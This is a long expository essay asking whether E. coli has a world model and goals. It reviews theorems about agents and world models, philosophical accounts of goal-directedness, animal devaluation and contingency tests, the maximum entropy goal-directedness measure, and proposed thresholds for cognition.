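Every action could also have the same chance of leading to each result. Every choice would then be optimal, whatever those chances are. An agent's choices are therefore compatible with any value from 0 to 1 for any single transition probability, and no procedure can narrow that range.

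Such an agent might still use a world model to choose, but the theorem shows that it doesn't need one. A list of the best action for each target is enough. The list reflects a comparison between actions but doesn't contain the probabilities used to make that comparison.

### Why the theorems don't settle the case of *E. coli*

Both theorems are about agents that accept different goals. *E. coli* may look like an agent that plans one step ahead, because it decides from moment to moment whether to keep swimming or tumble, but nobody can give it a new goal. Replacing aspartate with another attractant changes the cell's environment but not its rule, and genetically engineering a new receptor creates a different cell with a different rule. An experimenter can't instruct one cell to swim up a gradient and then down it, or to visit two places in order.

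The main theorem shows that a certain kind of competence requires the information in a world model. Nothing follows about a system without that competence, so the theorem doesn't settle whether *E. coli* has a world model. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent could have learned a world model and still fail their definition, for instance because it plans badly. The case against a world model in *E. coli* has to rest on how the cell works, for example that its CheA activity just before a tumble is the same whichever direction it will face afterwards.

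Richens and colleagues also suggest how world models could have evolved. If an animal has to succeed at varied tasks on the first attempt, perhaps because failure means death, it needs the knowledge their theorem describes. Bacteria can do without this knowledge, at least where their task stays the same, because lineages differ in how they respond and natural selection favors those that do better.

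### Random choices and hidden states

Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

An agent's knowledge is harder to infer from its behaviour if it can choose at random. A robot that knew nothing about the door and tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would achieve its goal half the time, whatever P was. Since the best possible chance is at most one, its failure rate would never exceed a half. Cifuentes therefore requires a failure rate below a half. Such an agent must favour the likelier alternative when the difference is large enough, so an investigator can look for the value of k at which its preference changes. The guaranteed error is larger than before, about 0.18 instead of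 0.1 for P = 0.5, δ = 0 and 25 pushes.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't choose at random. "At most 12 openings in 25 pushes" covers millions of possible sequences of results. Cifuentes instead offers a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. Suppose that an optimal robot prefers three failures in a row to one success, but prefers one success to four failures in a row. Then

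(1 − P)⁴ ≤ P ≤ (1 − P)³

which puts P between about 0.28 and 0.32. With longer runs, the error shrinks faster than in the original theorem.

The theorem still holds when states are hidden, even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes calls this "somewhat counterintuitive" but explains that the goals set no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually reach the right state and take the right action as often as the goal requires. It doesn't have to recognize the state or know when it has succeeded. Its only real decision is the initial choice between the two alternatives, and for that it needs to know which is more likely.

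This weakens the link between the theorem and ordinary competence. The agent could navigate very badly and still satisfy the theorem's conditions, provided it made the right first choices. Cifuentes suggests that the result might fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. It does fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes rather than the true state. If all states look the same to an agent, it can be optimal for such goals without knowing any transition probabilities. That version is closer to an organism's situation, since an organism can respond only to what its receptors detect.

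### Whether the model is in the agent

The investigator certainly recovers a world model, but it is less clear that the agent contained one. In the door example, the agent made a series of choices, and the investigator turned them into a probability. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, encodes a model. They do not prove that the agent uses the model, for example to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

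The difference is clear in a hypothetical agent that consists of a huge lookup table, with a correct action listed for every goal and history. An engineer who knew P wrote the table, and the agent only looks up entries. The investigator could recover P by finding where the entries for the door change from "right arm" to "left arm". The information is in the table, but the agent never calculates or consults a probability.

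One reply is that such a list would be impossibly long for any realistic range of goals, so a real agent would need a more compact way to produce its choices. This is plausible and resembles Wentworth's argument about limited memory, but the theorem doesn't prove it because the theorem assumes no limit on memory.

The goals may also already contain the answer. To choose correctly between "at most k openings" and "more than k", an agent must in effect say whether P is above or below a certain value, so it is not very surprising that its choices reveal P. Cifuentes similarly observes that P is the only thing about the world that matters for these goals. The theorem is still significant for agents that can pursue almost any goal they are given, since these goals would be among them. For an agent that is competent only at everyday tasks, someone would have to show that those tasks reveal as much.

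The recovered model, however, depends much less on the observer than the beliefs that Virgo and colleagues attribute to a doorstop. Richens and colleagues make a similar contrast with older theorems that fit beliefs and preferences to an agent's choices. Such a theorem might assign beliefs even to an agent that acts at random, although random action requires no knowledge. The procedure that Richens and colleagues use has to return the environment's true probabilities, within the stated error, and an observer can't choose those freely.

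If two features of the environment always change together, even a perfect set of transition probabilities may not show which one affects the other. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent can pursue new goals without knowing this, but needs to know it to adapt when the environment changes.

To find out whether an agent uses a model, researchers would have to intervene on its internal workings. For example, they might alter whatever makes the robot treat the door as likely to open. If the robot uses a single estimate for every goal, its choices should change for all the goals that involve the door, including ones it has never pursued. Altering one entry in a lookup table would change only one choice. This test would be hard to apply to *E. coli* because its chemotaxis system serves only one rule.

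## What makes behaviour goal-directed

Many biologists would say that *E. coli* has a goal when it swims towards food. Behaviour is goal-directed if it happens in order to bring about an outcome, and most of the disagreement is about what "in order to" means. Rain fills ponds, for example, but it doesn't fall in order to fill them. Some accounts define the difference by a system's history, others by its movements or internal workings, and others by how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal.

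Three cases help to compare these accounts: *E. coli* swimming up a gradient of attractant, *E. coli* turning down its respiration genes when the temperature rises, and a thermostat keeping a room at 20 °C.

### Function

A trait's selected function is the effect that led natural selection to keep it. Hearts pump blood and also make a noise, but they helped animals survive by pumping, so pumping is their function. In the same sense, the function of chemotaxis is to bring cells to food. If the gut explanation is right, the function of the warming response is to prepare cells for low oxygen. A thermostat did not evolve, but its designer's intentions give it a function in a similar way.

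Something can have a function without having a goal. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity. Filan gives the example of a bottle cap in *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, an essay on how to recognize programs that pursue objectives. Water stays in the bottle much more reliably with the cap on, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for this purpose.

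When a behaviour has both a function and a goal, the two can differ. Some freshwater plankton move up and down during the day. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that their goal is to keep the light around them constant, because they also follow artificial lights, and that the function of the movement is to keep their oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks the function is more likely to be avoiding predators, but accepts that it can differ from the goal. *E. coli* swims towards α-methyl-aspartate, an attractant it can't use as food, so if chemotaxis has a goal, it is to reach a high concentration of attractant, even though its function is to find food.

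Selected function fits the warming response well because it explains why the response exists without attributing anything more to the cell. But a selected function isn't enough to show that the cell acts in order to bring something about, because antlers have one too, and they don't act.

### Feedback

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed that goal-directed behaviour depends on negative feedback, in which signals from the goal correct the behaviour while it is under way. A homing torpedo steers by the sound of its target ship. If the ship turns, the sound comes from a new angle and the torpedo turns as well. Rosenblueth and his colleagues treated prediction as a refinement of feedback. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

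The thermostat is a textbook case of such feedback. Chemotaxis also involves feedback, because a cell's swimming changes the concentration it meets, and that change affects how long it keeps swimming. But the cell has no target concentration, so it has no error to reduce. The loop that returns CheA activity to its baseline does have a set point, but nobody thinks the cell swims to keep that activity steady.

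Warmth turns down the respiration genes in *E. coli*, and no known part of this link detects whether the oxygen then runs out. The bacterium therefore seems to prepare for a later condition without feedback from it. This response doesn't fit a scheme in which prediction refines feedback.

Feedback also can't explain the pursuit of things that don't exist. People have searched for the Holy Grail and the philosopher's stone, neither of which could send a signal to correct the search. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised this problem in 1959. It applies to animals too, since a salmon may swim towards a home stream that has dried up.

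### Persistence and plasticity

The philosopher Ernest Nagel characterised goal-directed behaviour by two features, persistence and plasticity. A system is persistent if it returns to its course after a disturbance, and plastic if it can reach its goal from different starting points. The human body, for example, keeps the water content of the blood at about 90% whether a person has drunk too much or too little.

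A marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push from any side. Nagel did not count it as goal-directed because it has no internal parts that adjust to one another. Okasha doubts that this approach can succeed. In his view, no version has excluded the marble, picked out a single goal for each process and also allowed for goals that the system never reaches. One could instead define goal-directedness by what a system would do in other circumstances, but Tugby, in *The property of goal-directedness*, finds it difficult to do this without counterexamples, circularity or triviality.

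Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, set the search for a definition aside and measured the two features. They define persistence as

P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

N is the number of moves, G is the number that bring the system closer to its goal, and R is the share of moves that would do so by chance. P is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is towards the goal.

For plasticity, they plot the length of each path to the goal against its starting distance, and fit a straight line with slope S:

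Q = 1/S

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1, so its plasticity, Q, is also 1. If each extra millimetre of distance adds two millimetres to the path, Q is 0.5.

Lee and McShea applied both measures to *E. coli* in a channel with a steady gradient of α-methyl-aspartate. They divided the tracks into half-second moves and counted a move as good if it went up the gradient. With R = 0.5, persistence was about 0.04 in most of the channel, so about 52% of moves went up and 48% down. Plasticity was 0.71 for one finishing line and 0.50 for another further up the gradient.

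Lee and McShea also asked a person to find a hidden heat source under a metal plate by touch, one grid point at a time. Over 40 attempts, persistence ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 at moderate distances, and plasticity was 0.18. The person was more persistent than the bacteria but less plastic. They don't read much into the comparison because the tasks were very different, but they conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and has at least two partly independent components.

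The estimate of the bacteria's plasticity is probably too high. The calculation includes only cells that reached the finishing line during filming, so it leaves out many that started far away and wandered. This makes long distances look easier to cover than they were. Lee and McShea mention this selection but doubt that it biases the slope.

The same measures could apply to a room's temperature, which moves along a scale instead of through space. For the warming response, they could show how reliably respiration proteins reach their new, lower level. But that would test the stability of a gene circuit, and a circuit that settled just as reliably at a useless level would score equally well.

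Anyone using these measures has to specify the goal in advance. Lee and McShea also set no threshold for counting a system as goal-directed, and say that the numbers alone aren't enough to decide whether it is.

### Attributing goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett asks whether it helps to treat a system as having goals. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means assuming that a system has certain beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what makes sense given them. He sees no sharp line between really having beliefs and desires and behaving as if one did.

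We can predict a thermostat's behaviour by attributing desires and beliefs to it, though this adds little. If the thermostat "wants" the room at 20 °C and "believes" the room is at 18 °C, it should turn on the heater, but anyone who knows the wiring could predict that too.

Treating *E. coli* as if it had beliefs and desires works up to a point. A cell that "wants" to reach the source of an attractant should drift towards it, as real cells do. When the concentration rose everywhere at once in Berg and Brown's experiment, one could say that the cells made longer runs because they wrongly "believed" they were heading the right way. But deciding which mistakes to attribute to the cell requires knowing how its receptors work, and the receptors then explain the behaviour without the beliefs.

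The stance can also suggest experiments, and Okasha reports that Dennett recommends it to biologists partly for this reason. Treating bacteria as if they expected low oxygen after warming is a good way to come up with the warming experiment. But the stance can also mislead. *Portia* spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when the detour hides the prey from view. Experiments show that they choose each direction with a simple rule that depends on horizontal lines in their field of view, though they seem to plan the route in advance.

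Filan also objects to the view that a system pursues an objective only if its behaviour is easier to predict from the objective than from its mechanism. On that view, a program would stop pursuing its objective once somebody had its source code and could calculate what it would do. Biologists understand the chemotaxis system nearly that well, but it would be odd if the cell had lost a goal because they studied it.

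Fulda (2017), in *Natural Agency*, argues that bacteria can have purposes without having beliefs or desires. On this account, agency is the capacity to respond to affordances, psychology's term for the opportunities an environment offers an organism. Food is something to approach, and a toxin is something to avoid. Fulda argues that bacteria are too adaptive to be mere automata but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that thinking agents have. Fulda classes them as adaptive agents, on a continuum that runs from single cells to the most sophisticated thinkers.

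Chemotaxis fits this account well. The warming response fits less well, because the account concerns the behaviour of the whole organism, and a warmed cell changes its proteins rather than its movements. A thermostat presumably isn't an agent, since nothing in the room is good or bad for it.

Many people would give the same verdicts on the three cases. But if selection has built a fixed rule into *E. coli*, it is hard to see what calling the bacterium an "agent" adds to a description of the rule. To justify the word, we would need behaviour that the rule fails to predict, or a measure of how adaptive a system must be to count as more than an automaton.

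### Acting for an outcome

Animal psychologists often use "goal-directed" in a much stricter sense, and they have tests for it. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) restate their 1990 argument that an animal's action calls for an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires only if there is evidence that it results from a belief about what the action will bring about, combined with a desire for that outcome.

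A goal-directed action should change if its outcome loses value or if the action stops producing that outcome. According to Dissegna et al. (2024), only goal-directed actions require an animal to know their consequences. In world-model terms, the animal needs action-conditional prediction and an evaluation of the outcome that can change.

#### The devaluation test

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. It might press because it wants food and knows that pressing brings it. Or it might have formed a habit, so that seeing the lever triggers the pressing. Under ordinary conditions, the rat would behave the same way in either case.

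*Investigating habits*, a review of methods, describes how the psychologist Christopher Adams separated the two. After rats had learned to press a lever for food, he gave them the food together with lithium chloride, which makes rats feel sick, so they came to dislike the food. When he returned them to the lever, rats with moderate training pressed less. Their pressing therefore depended on what they now thought of the food, even though pressing had never brought them food they disliked.

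The lever must deliver no food during the final test. If it did, the rats could learn from new experience that pressing now brought something unpleasant, and even a habit would weaken. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* gives this reason for testing without reward.

Rats might also press less because they are less hungry or still unwell. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) describes a design that controls for this. Mice learned to press a lever for a liquid food in one flavour. Before one test, they had 45 minutes to fill up on that flavour, and before another, they filled up on a different flavour. They consumed similar amounts both times, but mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour the lever had delivered.

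Long training can turn an action into a habit that persists even after its outcome is devalued. But many actions stay sensitive to the value of their outcome even after extensive training. The same movement by the same kind of animal can therefore be goal-directed at one time and habitual at another.

#### The contingency test

The other test changes the relation between action and outcome. It uses the same measure of contingency as Rescorla's random control, with the animal's action in place of the light:

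P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

An experimenter can give the rat food just as often when it doesn't press as when it does, so that pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that presses because pressing brings food should then stop, even though it still likes the food and still receives it.

In an omission schedule, the action prevents the reward. Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. The pecking gradually stopped, so the food came back, and the pigeon started to peck again. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

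Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff had objected to such tests, arguing that an animal that still gets food on some trials could reasonably go on believing that approaching the signal works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the timing doesn't fit this explanation. The pigeon started pecking again after trials in which it had held back and been rewarded. Those rewards made the signal predict food again, and the bird pecks at signals that predict food. Pecking looked like an action taken to get food only when it didn't prevent the food from coming.

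#### How far to trust the tests

An animal can fail a test for goal-directed behaviour even when its behaviour is goal-directed. Suppose that rats learn to press a lever for sugar solution while hungry, and an experimenter then makes them thirsty instead. They adjust their pressing to the solution's new value only if they have drunk it while thirsty before. An experimenter who didn't know this could see no change and wrongly conclude that the pressing was a habit.

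Okasha thinks the contingency test demands too much. An animal might act from states that resemble beliefs and desires, yet be unable to learn which of its actions causes which reward. He prefers to attribute goals when behaviour is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible, though he accepts that this criterion is vague.

The stricter tests are better for microbes. As Heyes and Dickinson point out, evolution makes behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, whatever mechanism produces it. The only way to find out whether the individual is acting on what it knows is to change the relations in its environment that held while the behaviour evolved. The complexity of the behaviour is a poor substitute for this test, as *Portia* shows.

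#### Simple animals

Insects pass a version of the devaluation test. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* describes experiments in which crickets went without water for three days and then received four pairings of an odour with water. The next day, the researchers let them drink as much as they wanted. The crickets no longer preferred the odour, and control experiments showed that they could still smell and were still willing to explore. Crickets trained for longer still preferred the odour after drinking enough. Honey bees that have learned to associate an odour with sugar similarly respond less to the odour after they learn to associate the sugar with bitter quinine.

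These experiments show that the insect's response depends on the current value of what it expects. They don't show that the insect knows what its own actions do, because the water or sugar followed the odour whatever the insect did. A cricket could expect water and approach the odour for the same reason that the pigeon pecked at its signal. To test whether the insect knows what its actions do, an experimenter would have to vary the results of those actions.

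Hinkle and Wood's experiment on *Stentor* comes close to a contingency test. The cells swam down more and more often even though the exit was at the top, so swimming down didn't depend on whether it led to escape. An experimenter could test the box jellyfish similarly by making collisions equally likely whether or not the animal turned away from a stripe. If it kept turning, it would probably be responding to the expected collision rather than to the effect of turning.

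### What follows for microbes

*E. coli* would probably fail the contingency test. It keeps preparing for low oxygen when it warms up, or for maltose when it meets lactose, even after the one no longer follows the other, until selection weakens the response over many generations. A rat in a similar situation would change its behaviour within its own lifetime.

This is an inference from evolution experiments that weren't designed to test whether the cells act for an outcome. The evolved cells responded more weakly than their ancestors, and this difference was inherited, so the spread of mutants explains it much better than learning does. But nobody followed individual cells through a series of false alarms, so a cell might still adjust its response slightly within its lifetime.

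A direct test would warm cells several times within a few hours without removing the oxygen, and measure whether each warming turned down the respiration genes less than the one before. Because a decline might only show that the cells had habituated to warmth, the test would also need to compare them with cells that received the same warmings along with periods of low oxygen, in the usual order.

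Devaluation is harder to apply. For the link between lactose and maltose, an experimenter could make maltose less valuable by supplying plenty of glucose, a better food. But glucose directly turns down the genes for using many other sugars, so a drop in the proteins for using maltose would not show that the cells had expected maltose and no longer needed it.

*E. coli* cells swim towards α-methyl-aspartate even though it doesn't feed them, but this does not by itself show that they fail a devaluation test. Rats will work for saccharin, which doesn't feed them either, and nobody concludes that they lack goals. The test for a rat is whether it stops working for saccharin when saccharin loses its appeal. An equivalent test for *E. coli* would need to change how a cell values an attractant without changing the receptors that detect it, and it is not clear that the cell has anything corresponding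 to such a value.

A response to a cue therefore depends on different things from an action taken for an outcome. The warming response in *E. coli* depends on the temperature and on the links the cell inherited. A rat's lever pressing can also depend on what the rat has learned that pressing does, and on how much it wants the result now. In *E. coli*, the outcome has its effect through reproduction, so it helps explain why cells with this response are common, but not why a particular cell turns down its genes today.

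### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The tests for animals require an experimenter who can change what the animal wants or what its actions do. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose a measure that can be calculated from behaviour and a description of the environment. They build on Dennett's idea that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to predict what the system does. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better the system's behaviour can be predicted by assuming it pursues the goal than by assuming it acts at random.

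To calculate it, one chooses a decision, such as which way a mouse turns, and a utility function, which scores the possible results. One also needs a prediction of how the mouse would behave if it pursued a high score. A perfectly competent mouse would always choose the best option, but real agents make mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of competence. With a single decision, this gives

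π(action) = exp(β·U(action)) / Σ exp(β·U)

where π(action) is the predicted chance of an action, U(action) is its expected score, and the sum covers all the available actions. β stands for competence. When β is 0, every action is equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes almost certain. MEG is then

MEG = max over β of the average of [ln π(action) − ln(1/k)]

Here k is the number of options, and the average is over the actions the system actually takes. A good prediction gives those actions a high probability, so the logarithm of that probability is close to zero.

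Suppose that a mouse stands between two places, one of which contains cheese. It can smell the cheese and moves towards it 80% of the time. Cheese scores +1 and no cheese scores −1. The best prediction should also give an 80% chance of moving towards the cheese:

e^β / (e^β + e^−β) = 0.8, so β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The average logarithm is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would give ln ½, or −0.69. MEG is the difference, 0.19. If the scores were +2 and −2, the best β would be half as large and the result would be the same.

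| Chance of moving towards the cheese | MEG |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 52% | 0.0008 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

In Lee and McShea's data, 52% of *E. coli*'s half-second moves went up the gradient. If each move were a separate choice between up and down, MEG would be 0.0008 per move. MEG adds up over decisions, so about 870 moves, or a little over seven minutes of swimming, would provide as much evidence as one choice by a mouse that never errs. The comparison is rough because a bacterium doesn't choose its direction, but it shows how behaviour that looks almost random from moment to moment can provide strong evidence of a goal over time.

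In the table's first row, a mouse that always avoids the cheese surprisingly gets the maximum score, because its behaviour is as predictable from the cheese as that of a mouse that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such behaviour a negative sign. The sign matters for the warming response. If growth is the goal, a cell that always turned down its respiration genes on warming, and only then, could get the maximum score in an environment where low oxygen follows warming. Without the sign, it could get the same score in an environment where more oxygen follows and the response is harmful.

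A system's maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is always zero for anything its decisions can't affect. *E. coli* is therefore not goal-directed towards the loss of oxygen in the gut, however well its response to warming predicts that loss. The measure rightly separates predicting an event from influencing it. The warming response can have a nonzero MEG only for something it affects, such as growth.

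The result depends heavily on which goal one measures. Almost any system that acts predictably looks perfectly goal-directed with respect to its own actions. A thermostat that always turns on the heater below 20 °C gets the maximum score for "turning on the heater below 20 °C". The measure is more informative if the goal is a result of the action. It also gives lower scores for easier goals. MacDermott and colleagues simulated an agent that had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, the best agent's score went down, because many other behaviours would also have succeeded.

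MEG also describes behaviour only under the observed conditions. Before the food loses its value, a rat that presses a lever out of habit and one that presses it to get food could have the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how a system responds to interventions might separate true goals from ones that only happen to fit the behaviour. Devaluing the food is one such intervention.

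### Bubbles and bacteria

A commenter on Filan's essay argued that goals exist only in the observer's interpretation. Bubbles in a pot of boiling water appear, travel along a pressure gradient, grow, split, sometimes merge, and vanish at the surface. Described from outside, they look much like bacteria. One could say a bubble rises to maximize its volume, since it expands as the pressure falls. According to the commenter, people don't see bubbles as agents because they understand how bubbles work, and they would stop seeing bacteria as agents if they understood them equally well.

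The comparison is a problem for accounts that consider only movement. A bubble rises from any depth and keeps rising after a current pushes it aside. Its persistence and plasticity would both be close to 1, far above the 0.04 that Lee and McShea measured for persistence in *E. coli*. MEG doesn't automatically exclude the bubble either. A bubble that always rises gets the maximum score of 0.69 if one treats its direction as a decision between up and down, but zero if rising is its only option. Another commenter made a similar point, that bubbles count as pursuing lower pressure only if one says they have the option of moving some other way.

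A bubble and a bacterium differ in how a gradient affects them. Pressure is greater below a bubble than above it, and this difference pushes the bubble up. A bacterium in a gradient of aspartate swims with its own energy, and the aspartate affects its course only by binding to receptors, which alter a chain of reactions that ends at the motors.

Because the signal is separate from the force that moves the cell, experimenters can interfere with one without affecting the other. They can disable the cell's memory by removing CheR and CheB, or give it a false signal by raising the concentration everywhere at once. They can't give a bubble a false signal about pressure, because the pressure itself moves the bubble.

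A bacterium also differs from a bubble in having a memory. If one cell has just come from a richer patch and another from a poorer one, their methylation levels differ even when they reach the same concentration, and so do their chances of tumbling. A bubble's motion also depends a little on its past, for instance through its speed and the swirling water behind it, but no part of the bubble stores an earlier pressure for comparison with the present one.

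Cells and bubbles also have different histories. Chemotaxis exists, and its parts fit together, because cells that climbed gradients of attractant left more descendants. Bubbles don't inherit their tendency to rise, so selection didn't shape it.

Biologists found these differences by working out how chemotaxis works, which counts against the claim that a system no longer has goals once we understand it. Filan makes the same point about software. He can fully understand and reproduce a standard algorithm for choosing repeatedly among uncertain options, but it still seems to him to be optimizing something.

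A bacterium, unlike a bubble, uses a signal to control a source of energy, but so does a thermostat. The bacterium can still be called goal-directed if the term means that a system steers by a signal or has a selected function. The comparison with a thermostat would be a successful objection to the claim that a bacterium climbs a gradient because it knows what swimming will bring and wants the result.

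## Proposed thresholds and the case for a gradual scale

A rat can press a lever because it has learned what pressing does, but as far as anyone knows, a bacterium can't act for that kind of reason. So goal-directedness in this strict sense must have started somewhere between them. Researchers have proposed several thresholds for it, or for the related ideas of cognition and consciousness, but they don't all use the word "threshold" in the same sense.

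A threshold can be set by definition. When astronomers changed the definition of "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped being one, though nothing about Pluto had changed. A threshold can also mark an abrupt change in mechanism, as when water freezes at 0 °C. Or it can be a practical cut on a continuous scale, as when doctors treat blood pressure above a certain level even though the risk rises smoothly through that level.

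Experiments can show whether a mechanism changes abruptly and help place a practical threshold. They can't refute a definition, though they may show that it groups very different things together. Facchin argues in *Why can't we say what cognition is* that nobody can currently define cognition, because rival research traditions imply different definitions and we have no good reason to prefer one of them.

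In *Transitions in cognitive evolution*, Barron, Halina and Klein (2023) look for changes in mechanism instead. They propose five major transitions in how nervous systems are organized to compute, each allowing new kinds of cognition to evolve. According to *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition*, the nervous system itself has long been a candidate for such a transition.

One objection to a sharp threshold is that evolution works in small steps. Godfrey-Smith (2021), in *Gradualism and the Evolution of Experience*, holds that complex new traits "do not jump into existence as wholes". Small steps can still lead to an abrupt change, however. A circuit with delayed negative feedback settles at a steady level if the feedback is weak and starts to oscillate once it is strong enough. Mutations that strengthened the feedback a little at a time could therefore produce a clock quite suddenly.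 In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution* (2025), Godfrey-Smith asks whether some especially important inventions might fall into a natural order even though evolution branches.

### From anticipation to goals

Anticipation might look like such an invention. The argument that it marks the start of goal-directedness has two premises:

1. To anticipate a later condition, an organism needs a model of what is coming.
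2. If a model guides an organism's behaviour, that behaviour is goal-directed.

It follows that an organism that anticipates is goal-directed. If organisms that only react have no goals, goal-directedness starts with anticipation.

Some researchers reject the first premise. They distinguish "weak" anticipation, which relies on an internal model, from "strong" anticipation, which *The ADaptation and Anticipation Model (ADAM) of sensorimotor synchronization* describes as arising from lawful regularities between a system and its surroundings. *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* mentions semiconductor lasers and electronic circuits that anticipate although they cannot infer anything. Usually, one laser or circuit receives a signal from another and comes to run slightly ahead of it.

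These devices are weak counterexamples. The follower typically obeys the same equations as the leader, so Rosen could call it a model of the leader. Running ahead also does not prepare a laser for anything.

In *E. coli*, warming turns down the respiration genes, but no known part of the cell represents the coming loss of oxygen. The clock of *S. elongatus* is a better candidate for a model, because it keeps running through a daily cycle even when the cell is in constant light. Both organisms prepare for a later condition, so if "model" is defined to include the clock but exclude the link between heat and genes, preparing doesn't require a model.

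Behaviour alone often can't show whether a model is present, even in people. A driver on a winding road looks ahead and starts steering before each bend. According to *Visual anticipation of the future path*, this could come from an internal representation of the road or from a controller that responds directly to what the driver sees.

The second premise fails for models that only predict events. A cyanobacterium in constant light keeps preparing for night, and the pigeon that had learned to predict food kept returning to pecking even when pecking prevented the food. In both cases a prediction guides the organism's behaviour, but the organism doesn't choose that behaviour for its result.

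The second premise is much more plausible if the model predicts what would follow from different actions, as the strict tests for animals require. But microbes can anticipate without such predictions, so the first premise is true only if "model" means something weaker. The argument fails because its two premises need different senses of the word.

Goal-directedness in a looser sense doesn't need anticipation either. A thermostat keeps a room near a set temperature just by reacting to feedback. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that is optimal only for goals it can reach in one step doesn't need a world model.

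### Three imagined creatures

Corcoran, Pezzulo and Hohwy (2020), in *From allostatic agents to counterfactual cognisers*, set a threshold that requires more than anticipation. Their threshold is for cognition, not goal-directedness, but it depends on the same difference between predicting events and predicting the results of actions.

Corcoran and colleagues use the free energy principle, a mathematical account of living things developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. An organism can survive only in a narrow range of conditions, so it must avoid sensory states that are improbable for its kind. The "surprise" of a sensory state s is −ln p(s), which is large when s is improbable. Dry land, for example, is very surprising for a fish. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, because it doesn't know everything that causes its sensations. But it can reduce free energy, a quantity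 that depends only on its own states and is never smaller than the surprise. Corcoran and colleagues acknowledge that a system may behave as if it were minimizing free energy without calculating anything.

Corcoran and colleagues' first creature is a simplified *E. coli*. It has a fixed expectation of plentiful food and registers an error when it detects less. It keeps swimming if the error has shrunk since the last sample and tumbles if the error has grown. They describe it as "locked in a perpetual present". It can't tell one attractant from another or remember where it has been, and a brief drop in food can make it tumble out of a rich stream.

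The second creature has a clock and an extra layer of processing that tracks slower changes. It lives in a liquid that thickens on cold nights, which makes swimming use more energy. At first it responds to the extra effort by tumbling more, as if it were in a poor patch. Over time it associates one phase of its clock with high energy use regardless of what it does, and moves the reactions that use the most energy to the day. It then slows down before the evening cools and becomes active on schedule even on an unusually cold morning. Corcoran and colleagues don't suggest that real clocks arose this way.

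This creature anticipates, but it adjusts only slowly to a new pattern and never compares possible actions. The third creature can compare courses of action, or policies, by working out what it would sense if it followed each one under different assumptions about the world. Suppose sunlight dries up patches of food. The creature compares a sunny world with a shady one and judges which is more like its own. If its world seems sunny, it stays in the shade even as the food there declines, because a tumble might carry it into the sun.

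To choose, the creature calculates the expected free energy of each policy, which is the sum of two terms:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

risk = Σ q(o) ln[q(o)/p(o)]

Here q(o) is the predicted chance of an outcome o under the policy, and p(o) is the chance the creature would prefer o to have. Ambiguity is how uncertain the creature would be about its observations even if it knew the true state of the world. If the creature prefers to find food 90% of the time, a policy that would find food 80% of the time has a risk of 0.04, and one that would find it half the time has a risk of 0.51. If both policies are equally ambiguous, the creature chooses the first.

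The calculation needs a separate q for every policy, so it requires action-conditional prediction. It also gives the creature a reason to explore, because an action that reveals whether the world is sunny or shady may be worth taking even if it yields no food.

Corcoran and colleagues place the start of cognition between the second creature and the third. In their view, a cognitive agent can detach itself from the present and use representations of situations that aren't actual.

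Corcoran and colleagues considered matching the creatures to real groups: single cells to the first, reptiles and fish to the second, and rodents, primates and birds of the crow family to the third. But real bacteria don't fit this scheme. Citing the warming and lactose experiments, among others, the researchers suggest that all living things may have at least some of the second creature's abilities. They would count *E. coli* as a cognitive agent if it turned out to seek information that resolved an uncertainty and used it to plan where to swim next.

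The proposal describes a real difference in mechanism. No matter how much its clocks improved or how many layers it gained, the second creature still couldn't compare policies. But calling this difference the start of cognition is a choice of definition. The difference could also have evolved gradually, with animals first comparing two actions one moment ahead, then more actions and longer sequences. Corcoran and colleagues regard the differences among counterfactual agents as a matter of degree. They add that a single scale would be the better description if complex cognition simply emerges as prediction becomes more powerful.

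Their criterion may also be stricter than goal-directedness requires. A rat could pass the devaluation and contingency tests by knowing what pressing the lever brings in its present cage, without imagining a different cage.

### A lower threshold: predictive control of the body

Kiverstein and Sims replied in 2021 that this threshold is too strict, because it rules out cognition in organisms that learn, form memories and make decisions but can't reason about situations that aren't actual. They place the start of cognition at allostatic control, which means acting in advance to keep the body's condition within safe limits. An example is filling a water bottle before crossing a desert, when you aren't yet thirsty.

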